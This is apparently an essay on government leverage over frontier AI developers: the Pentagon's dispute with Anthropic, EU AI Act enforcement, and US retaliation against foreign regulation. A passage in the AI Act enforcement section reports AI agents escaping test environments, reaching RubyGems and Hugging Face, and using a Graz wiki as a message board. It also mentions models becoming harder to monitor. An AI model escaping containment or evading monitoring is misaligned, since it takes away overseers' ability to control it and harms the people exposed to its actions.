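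The D.C. Circuit majority focused on future models. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the Pentagon can't run on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That is true of AI in general, including OpenAI's and Google's models, so Anthropic differed only in stating its limits openly and refusing to drop them. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

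The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). It doesn't restore the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

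The pressure changed Anthropic's conduct, since the company gave up most of its military restrictions before the public fight began. It kept the last two through a presidential ban, and it could afford to. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic reported in February. The company had also offered Claude to civilian agencies for a nominal $1.

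The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was far greater. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. If the full ban had stood, Anthropic expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. A government that can control whom its contractors deal with has much more leverage than its own spending gives it, so Lin's ruling on the contractor ban matters more to other laboratories than the Pentagon's right to drop a supplier.

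### Eight companies say yes

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The companies had accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic resisted, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of them were still settling the details and that the Pentagon didn't disclose what it was paying. Michael told CNBC that relying on one partner had been irresponsible.

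Warren cited reports that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give in. Because the Pentagon hadn't published the contracts, she also asked whether any of the eight had won narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the day after Trump's ban, and Amodei told his staff that its safety layer was "safety theater". Without the contract text, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept real limits or gave them up.

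In June Trump extended the approach to the whole national security establishment in a memorandum, NSPM-11. It tells agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and to ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify a system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

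The rule on modifications is a kind of safety condition, since a military needs to trust its software to stay the same. But it protects the customer from the developer, and a customer has little reason to ask for limits like Amodei's two, which protected other people from the customer.

Civilian agencies work under different rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions about matters such as someone's rights or safety. An order that July barred agencies from buying language models with ideological bias. The April instructions replaced ones the Biden administration had issued about a year earlier, and NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden memorandum. A new president can rewrite such conditions within weeks, unless Congress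 has put them into law, as it did with energy-saving equipment.

### What other governments ask for

Other governments' AI purchasing rules also mostly concern their own use of a system. Canada's directive on automated decisions, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to score a system's likely impact before using it and to keep the right to access and test proprietary software. The European Commission's model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, include many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but public buyers need not use them. California's guidelines of March 2024 require suppliers to disclose generative AI in what they sell and officials to assess the risks before signing a contract.

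These conditions could stop a welfare office from buying a bad system, but they don't limit dangerous capabilities or require a test before a laboratory releases a model. A supplier can usually meet them with paperwork about one product. By the cost rule above, they should have little effect on anyone else's model.

### Whether smaller buyers could set terms together

Groups of buyers have set safety conditions before. In 2001 the World Health Organization began checking medicines for HIV and related diseases, including the factories that made them. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the treatment in poor countries, then bought only drugs that had passed this check or been approved by a strict national regulator. Indian manufacturers, who supplied most of the donor-funded HIV drugs, met the standard because donors were almost the whole market for those drugs. The United States, the largest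 donor, at first insisted on approval by its own regulator.

Governments are a small part of the market for AI. If ten of them each signed a contract as large as the Pentagon's with Anthropic, together they would spend about $1 billion a year, or 7 percent of the company's revenue at its February rate. The share would be lower now because sales have grown. A laboratory could also break up such a group by offering one member a discount, and the $1 deals in Washington show how low the price might go.

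A group that small could still ask a laboratory for things that take little extra work, such as prompt warning of a serious failure or the results of tests it has already run. A laboratory that prepares a test report for one government can easily send it to twenty. The group couldn't expect the laboratory to delay a release, because it would have to delay the model for all its customers to satisfy 7 percent of them. The members would also need another supplier, and the obvious substitutes for American models are Chinese open-weight ones, which some of those governments would be reluctant to use in their ministries.

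## Conditions for selling in foreign markets

Governments buy only a small share of the world's AI, but they also decide what companies may sell in their territory. These market access conditions, such as car safety rules and limits on pesticide residues in food, apply to any foreign company that sells there, so the company's home government doesn't have to agree to them. A company can avoid them by staying out of the market.

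### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels Effect" to the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe, first in a 2012 article and then in a 2020 book. Sometimes other governments copy the rules. In other cases companies apply a European rule to all their customers, without any other government asking, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Bradford argued that this second kind of spread needs five conditions:

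1. The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
2. The regulator has the staff, expertise and legal power to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than other countries', since a company can usually sell a product that meets the strictest rule anywhere.
4. The rules apply to something that can't move abroad to escape them. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital moves easily.
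5. The company can't cheaply make one version for the regulated market and another for everyone else. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and American laboratories want to sell to them. But OpenAI and Anthropic already operate without selling in China, so companies can do without even a very large market.

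The second condition is doubtful. The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff. A regulator can inspect a laboratory without matching its spending on data centres, but it needs people who understand the models, and the laboratories are trying to hire the same people.

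On the third condition, the EU's rules for frontier models are stricter than anything in US federal law, though the leading laboratories had already promised to do much of what the rules require. The fourth condition holds for sales but not for training. A laboratory with customers in the EU cannot avoid the rules by moving its headquarters, but it can train its models anywhere, and the American companies mostly train theirs in the US.

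The fifth depends, as with purchasing conditions, on which part of the work a rule covers. A rule about training data, or about protecting the finished model from theft, would affect the model that everybody uses. Deployment is easy to vary by market, because a company can tell roughly where a user is and switch off a feature, add an age check, or launch at home first and in Europe months later. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung made a similar distinction between products that a company has to split early in development and products that it can split late. They expected European rules to spread more readily in the first case.

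### Comply everywhere, comply locally, or leave

Suppose a company earns a profit of 8 in a foreign market before a new rule takes effect there. Selling one compliant version worldwide would cost 4, including sales lost elsewhere. Making a separate version for that market would cost 3, plus the cost of splitting the product in two.

| Situation | One version worldwide | Separate version | What the company does | Profit it keeps |
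|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting costs 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Complies everywhere | 4 |
| Splitting costs 0.5 | 4 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | Complies only in that market | 4.5 |
| Splitting costs 2 and a stricter rule triples the other costs | 12 | 9 + 2 = 11 | Leaves | 0 |

With the original costs, the company applies the rule everywhere if keeping separate versions would cost more than 1, the difference between complying everywhere (4) and complying only in the regulator's market (3). The regulator can't keep gaining by demanding more, because at some point the company will give up that market, which is worth 8 to it.

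A company could also stay and break the rule. The EU's AI Act caps fines on makers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover is 100, the maximum fine is 3, and with an even chance of getting caught, it would lose at most 1.5 on average, which is less than the cheapest way of complying. But the Commission can also order a model off the market. The company then has an even chance of losing its whole profit of 8, an average loss of 4, which is more than the 3.5 it would pay for a separate version. The threat of removal therefore deters companies more than the fine does, provided they believe the Commission would carry it out.

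### Wheat that foreign millers didn't want

Monsanto, an American seed company, engineered a spring wheat to survive its weedkiller Roundup and asked American and Canadian regulators to clear it. It shelved the product on 10 May 2004. No American law required it to do so, and the US Food and Drug Administration completed its safety review that July without objecting.

The United States exported about half its wheat, and Japanese and European millers had said they didn't want the genetically modified grain. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold western Canada's crop, reported that more than four-fifths of its buyers wanted a guarantee that their wheat wasn't modified. Robert Wisner, an economist at Iowa State University, estimated that introducing modified wheat could lower the price of American spring wheat by about a third. Many American farmers therefore opposed the product, even though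 it was designed for them.

Keeping the new wheat separate from other wheat would have been expensive. Grain from many farms mixes in the same silos, trains and ships, and seeds spill, so growers who avoided the new wheat couldn't easily have proved it. Monsanto also had a commercial reason to drop the wheat, since the area planted with spring wheat had shrunk by nearly a quarter since 1997. Foreign buyers' refusal probably wasn't the only cause, but it made the product's weak commercial prospects much worse.

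Foreign rules tend to have less influence on producers when the foreign market is small. American farmers lost nearly all their corn sales to the EU in the late 1990s because Europe hadn't approved some of the genetically modified varieties they grew. The farmers kept planting those varieties because American livestock ate most of the crop.

The restraint on modified wheat lasted. In 2013 a farmer in Oregon found Monsanto's modified wheat in a field, years after the last trials, and Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases. Several importing countries had already approved another modified wheat, from the Argentine company Bioceres, when American regulators cleared it in 2024. The US government had supported modified crops throughout and had won a World Trade Organization case against Europe's approval delays, but a trade ruling could not force Japanese millers to buy the grain.

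European customers, by contrast, want American AI. Conditions on frontier models have to rely on regulators, with little help from buyers.

### What data protection law changed abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, or tracks them there, wherever the company is based. American firms made all three choices in the table. Microsoft offered the main new rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook complied in Europe, and moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to ones with its American parent, which left them outside the GDPR's coverage. The *Los Angeles Times* and several other American newspapers blocked European readers.

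In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, websites cut their connections to outside companies that supply services such as advertising and visitor tracking. Sites that the law didn't cover cut them too. Google lost less than its smaller competitors, so its share of the market grew.

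That is good evidence of a spillover, but a study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg suggests that part of the change was short-lived. The number of outside suppliers that European visitors encountered on more than 27,000 popular sites fell by about 15 percent in the week after the law took effect, but was back at its old level by the end of 2018. Jens Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), compared the privacy policies of hundreds of online services and found that many American ones treated European users differently from Americans, a distinction that costs almost nothing to write into a policy.

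Governments did copy the GDPR, with Brazil passing a similar law in 2018. The US Congress has passed no general privacy law.

### What the AI Act asks of frontier laboratories

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market. Makers must write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

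Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places further duties on makers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which covers all the leading American models. Their makers must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't require a licence or set a level of danger above which selling a model is illegal.

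A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, set its own levels of acceptable risk, give the Commission a report on each model, and send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

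Companies can comply without signing the code, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more questions (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety frameworks, the code mainly adds a government's right to ask whether they follow them. The code probably required more of companies with thinner frameworks, although Meta could decline to sign it and remain subject to the same law.

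### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. A company that gives misleading answers or refuses access also risks a fine. Christoph points out that a company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding, as it often does in competition cases.

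Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that they covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Some leading laboratories got no request at this stage because the Office was already talking to them.

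The agenda changed after AI agents escaped from test environments. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't reported an incident in May, when its models got out of testing and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI did file a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. It adds that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This access may be the most substantial thing Europe has obtained so far, since it came in the month when the White House was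 delaying British tests.

In October the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

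On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Office had announced no fine and no order to change or withdraw a frontier model. It had made the two American laboratories answer its questions, which they were obliged to do and did not publicly resist.

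Slow cases could still end in fines, because draft procedural rules would restart the five-year limit on fines each time the EU AI Office took one of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But frontier laboratories replace their models several times a year, so a fine in 2029 would punish a company for a model that nobody used any more.

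### Held back, delayed or altered

American companies have often given Europeans a different product, or the same one later. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Meta withheld its Llama models that handle both images and text from users based in the EU in 2024, and Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025. The companies mostly blamed data protection or competition law. These cases are evidence that companies can easily vary what they release by region, but they are weaker evidence about the AI Act's safety duties, which nobody could enforce at the time.

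Italy got both local and global changes. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The service returned with an age check for Italians and a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data. In the same week OpenAI let users everywhere switch off their chat history, which kept new chats out of training.

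Restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot, similarly came to vary by country in January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation. X, the social network that hosts Grok, said it would stop all users from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account, but would block the generation of such images only where they were illegal. The Commission opened its own investigation of Grok, under a different law, later that month.

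No frontier laboratory is publicly known to have delayed a model worldwide, or retrained one, because of the AI Act. In September the Commission would not say which model versions Europeans could use. The clearest interruption of 2026 came in June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

The AI Act is product law, and most of its duties begin with a sale. A laboratory may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

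| Duty | Model on sale in the EU | Model that stays inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Applies | Disputed |
| Report serious incidents | Applies | Disputed |
| Obey an order to withdraw the model | Applies | Nothing to withdraw |

The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That would cover a model in testing, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

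The Commission has two arguments for applying EU law to the escapes. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into Hugging Face is operating in those conditions, although its developer didn't mean to test it there. Second, people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger where the model later goes on sale, because the company then had to give the EU an assessment of it anyway.

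The EU AI Act's influence is weakest over a model that the company never sells. The Act's preamble leaves out models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. No court has decided whether this exemption covers a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next released one. If it does, a company could run its most dangerous systems at home without any European duty and sell Europe only their safer successors. Bradford's fourth condition, that the target of regulation can't move out of reach, would then fail.

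### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Ignoring the law would therefore cost a company almost nothing in fines, though few companies want to offend a regulator over administrative requirements.

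China requires more before a launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have been responsible for its political content, and services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This comes close to a licence. The rules don't constrain OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't sell in China, so the last row of the company's calculation already applies to them. Apple, which does sell there, turned to Alibaba for the AI features on Chinese iPhones. The rules also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't cover models used only internally, a gap the European rules may share.

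### Pooling the markets of middle powers

Middle powers are countries with large economies but no leading AI developer of their own, such as Japan, Canada, Britain and Brazil. In the last row of the table, the company left a market worth 8 because the cheapest way of complying cost 11. If a coalition of middle powers with markets worth another 6 adopted the same rule, leaving would cost 14, and the company would stay and comply.

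This works only if countries' rules are compatible, since each additional version adds to the cost of compliance. The rules can differ if governments accept each other's tests, which Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, calls functional equivalence. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the OECD, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The documents broadly shared aims such as accountability and data protection but differed in their methods. That makes mutual recognition easier to imagine. But a government can state an aim without giving anything up, and few of these aims concern the tests a frontier model must pass before release.

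Some middle powers also control supplies that the laboratories need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. A coalition that cut off these supplies would have far more power than one that only closed its markets, though it would hurt its own companies first.

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, doubts that foreign governments would use their power to set conditions for selling AI in their markets. It argues that middle powers have become less interested in strict governance because they worry about access to frontier technology, that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that the EU's code of practice is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. On this view, a coalition of these governments would fail before any company had to choose between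 meeting its conditions and leaving the market.

The company's calculation above assumes that the regulator never backs down. Suppose the pooled market is worth 14 to the company, but the coalition's economies would lose 20 without the model. The company can then expect the governments to give in first, and their potential loss grows as models improve. Some members would also lose more than others, so a laboratory or Washington could offer one of them early access and leave the rest with a smaller market. The events of June and September showed middle powers that Washington can take away both the models and the right to test them. That gives them a reason to cooperate with each other but, in the short run, a stronger reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

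The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly in response to American criticism, but kept the original date for the duties on general-purpose models. It still seeks agreements that would include the United States. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three European policy groups have asked EU leaders to support it. No group of governments has yet announced a shared condition that a frontier model must meet before it can be sold in their markets.

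## How the leading state pushes back against foreign rules

A foreign rule can withstand opposition from the companies it covers but still be dropped under pressure from their home government. The United States can retaliate with tariffs, sanctions or visa bans, which often hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In June 2026, President Trump threatened French winemakers with a 100 percent tariff because France taxes American technology companies.

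### What a threat is worth

A regulator is better off keeping a rule as long as V > p × L, where V is what the rule is worth to the regulator, p is the chance that the other state acts on its threat, and L is what the regulator would lose if that happened.

If a rule is worth €2 billion a year and Washington threatens tariffs that would cost the regulator's exporters €10 billion, the regulator would drop the rule once the chance of tariffs exceeds 20 percent, which is the rule's value divided by the loss from the tariffs. The expected loss is €1 billion at a 10 percent chance and €3 billion at 30 percent.

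This assumes that giving in would prevent the tariffs. If Washington might impose them anyway for some other reason, the regulator should count only how much dropping the rule reduces that risk.

| Chance of tariffs if the rule stays | Chance if the rule goes | What dropping the rule saves | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | €1 billion | Keep it |
| 30% | 0% | €3 billion | Drop it |
| 30% | 20% | €1 billion | Keep it |

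A state that puts tariffs on everybody therefore weakens its own threats. Bluffing also weakens them. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others, so foreign governments can't safely assume that p is zero or one.

### Old jets and long flights

In April 1999 the EU adopted a rule against older aircraft fitted with hush kits, devices that muffle an engine enough to meet international noise limits. European airlines could not add such aircraft to their fleets after May 2000, and most foreign aircraft with the kits would lose access to European airports in April 2002. American companies made the kits, and American airlines owned most of the aircraft, whose resale value fell. US officials put the cost at about $2 billion. They also had a good technical complaint, because the rule judged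 engines partly by their design and so banned some aircraft that were no louder than others it allowed.

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in March 1999 to ban Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, from American airports. A year later the US government filed a formal complaint at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In autumn 2001 ICAO's members agreed on a "balanced approach" to noise, in which each airport weighs several remedies. The EU repealed its noise rule in March 2002, days before the ban on foreign aircraft would have started. A new directive let individual airports restrict aircraft that only just met the noise limits, which gave Europe part of what it wanted without singling out American equipment.

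The EU's carbon charge on aviation met wider opposition. From January 2012, every airline flying to or from a European airport had to hold permits for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic. US airlines sued and lost at the EU's highest court. China forbade its airlines to take part without official approval and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. More than 20 governments, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, discussed countermeasures in Moscow. Airbus and several European airlines then asked European leaders to back away from the dispute.

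On 12 November 2012 the Commission suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. Congress finished passing its law the next day, and President Obama signed it two weeks later. The law let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply, a power no secretary has used. The Senate had passed the bill in September, so the Commission knew the law was coming. Its official reason for the suspension was to give ICAO time to agree on a worldwide scheme. ICAO agreed on a weaker one in 2016, which lets airlines offset their emissions. Airlines of any nationality still pay the charge for flights within Europe.

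### A shipping vote and the year after it

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, tried to charge ships for their emissions, which Europe had failed to do for long flights. Its Net-Zero Framework would make large ships pay into an international fund if their fuel missed a standard that tightened every year. This would be a binding multilateral rule, so the American campaign against it was obstruction in the full sense. The United States threatened to penalize countries that agreed on a rule among themselves.

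In April 2025, US diplomats left the talks on a net-zero framework for international shipping and warned of "reciprocal measures", but 63 delegations endorsed the framework anyway (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). The threats then became more specific. Four departments issued a joint statement in August, and by October the list of threats included port restrictions, visa limits, sanctions and fees (Beveridge & Diamond, *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, 2025).

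On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the adoption meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent. It would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. Lloyd's List reported that EU countries voted against the delay, apart from Greece and Cyprus, which abstained, while Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for it. Some countries that had backed the framework in April voted to adjourn, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

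The bargaining model helps explain why a country might switch. Suppose the framework is worth $50 million to a small state, and its vote has a 5 percent chance of deciding the result. Voting for the framework is then worth $2.5 million. If voting for it also brings a 10 percent chance of American port fees that would cost the state $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so the state votes for delay even though it would like the framework to pass. Some countries may have switched because they worried about freight costs rather than port fees, and the vote count doesn't show which.

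The adjourned session did not resume when the year was up. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework came through talks in September 2026 largely intact. But in early December the members agreed only to keep negotiating from a three-page outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as having one emissions target instead of two, at least at first, and letting shipowners invest in clean projects and earn a return instead of paying into the fund. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. China had by then joined the framework's supporters, but there was still not enough support to adopt it.

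The American threats continued through the final week. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. Zaritsky and Patrick estimate that the plan would cost each American only about $15 a year by 2030, and they think Washington objects mainly to a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends.

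### An exemption from the minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate. If a company paid less in one country, its home government could collect the difference, and if the home government didn't, other countries where the company did business could. American companies whose tax breaks had pushed their U.S. rate below 15 percent would therefore have owed foreign governments tax on profits made in the United States.

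Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill whose section 899 would have raised US taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors and companies from countries with taxes the House considered unfair. On 28 June the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from both kinds of collection, and Congress dropped section 899 before the bill became law. The nearly 150 countries working on the tax through the OECD accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026.

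The other governments can still charge a 15 percent minimum tax on profits that an American company makes inside their borders, but they gave up the power to apply it to profits the company makes elsewhere. They had a strong reason to settle because section 899 threatened investors directly and was part of a bill that Congress was certain to pass in some form.

### France kept its tax and Canada didn't

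Since 2019, France has taxed large technology companies at 3 percent of certain French revenues, mainly from online advertising and marketplaces. The US government investigated the tax that year and later announced a 25 percent tariff on about $1.3 billion of French goods such as handbags and cosmetics. France paused collection in 2020 but resumed it that December, and the US suspended the tariff the next month, before it took effect.

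*特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the threat against French wine as the latest of several attempts to make France give up the tax, which it was still collecting in July 2026. The tax brings in roughly €750 million a year, and French wine sales to the United States are worth around €2.4 billion. If a 100 percent tariff destroyed half of those sales, France would break even on keeping the tax at about a 60 percent chance of the tariff (0.75 divided by 1.2). The true break-even chance is higher, since a winemaker who loses a sale also saves some costs and can sell some bottles elsewhere. France has good reason to think the actual chance is lower, because seven years of threats have not led to a lasting tariff.

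Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a similar 3 percent tax on 27 June 2025. Canada cancelled the tax two days later, the night before the first payments were due. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had a great deal to lose. France sends less than a tenth, and it bargains over tariffs as part of the EU, which can retaliate on behalf of all its members.

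### Washington against EU digital law

Two EU laws have drawn most of the American anger. The Digital Markets Act limits how dominant platforms may favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act makes large platforms deal with illegal content. In July 2025 the EU and the United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, but the 50 percent tariff on steel and aluminium stayed. That November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower the metals tariff if Brussels eased enforcement of its digital rules (Corlin 2025, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*).

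In December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software maker SAP and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, among them. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans, and President Macron called them intimidation.

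Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told Corlin and Tadeo (2026) in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* that Brussels could not give away its digital laws but would open a "digital dialogue". The steel tariff stayed at 50 percent.

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a trade investigation in a post that he called formal notice of it (Corlin and Ruffino, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). Transport Topics noted that launching a new investigation would take months, though Trump could turn to a dormant one from his first term into European digital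 taxes.

In October the administration repeated that the steel tariff depended on softer digital enforcement, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). But the tariffs it imposed or proposed on Europe that year had other official grounds. New duties in July concerned forced labour. In November, Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reported another proposal, open for comment until January, based on excess manufacturing capacity. For Brussels this resembles the last row of the table above, because dropping the digital rules would not have protected European exporters from tariffs justified in other ways. That gave it less reason to drop them. By late November EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax of their own, according to a Politico story relayed in Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026).

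American pressure may still have affected enforcement. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would exceed €30 billion, and the July fine was a small fraction of that. Corlin and Tadeo noted in April that the EU had begun to stress cooperation rather than fines. First fines under a new law are often low, so the size of this one is weak evidence of American influence. But a regulator that wants to avoid a quarrel can choose its investigations and set its fines accordingly, without any visible change to the law.

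### Who delayed the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. The requirements would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU adopted a postponement in 2026.

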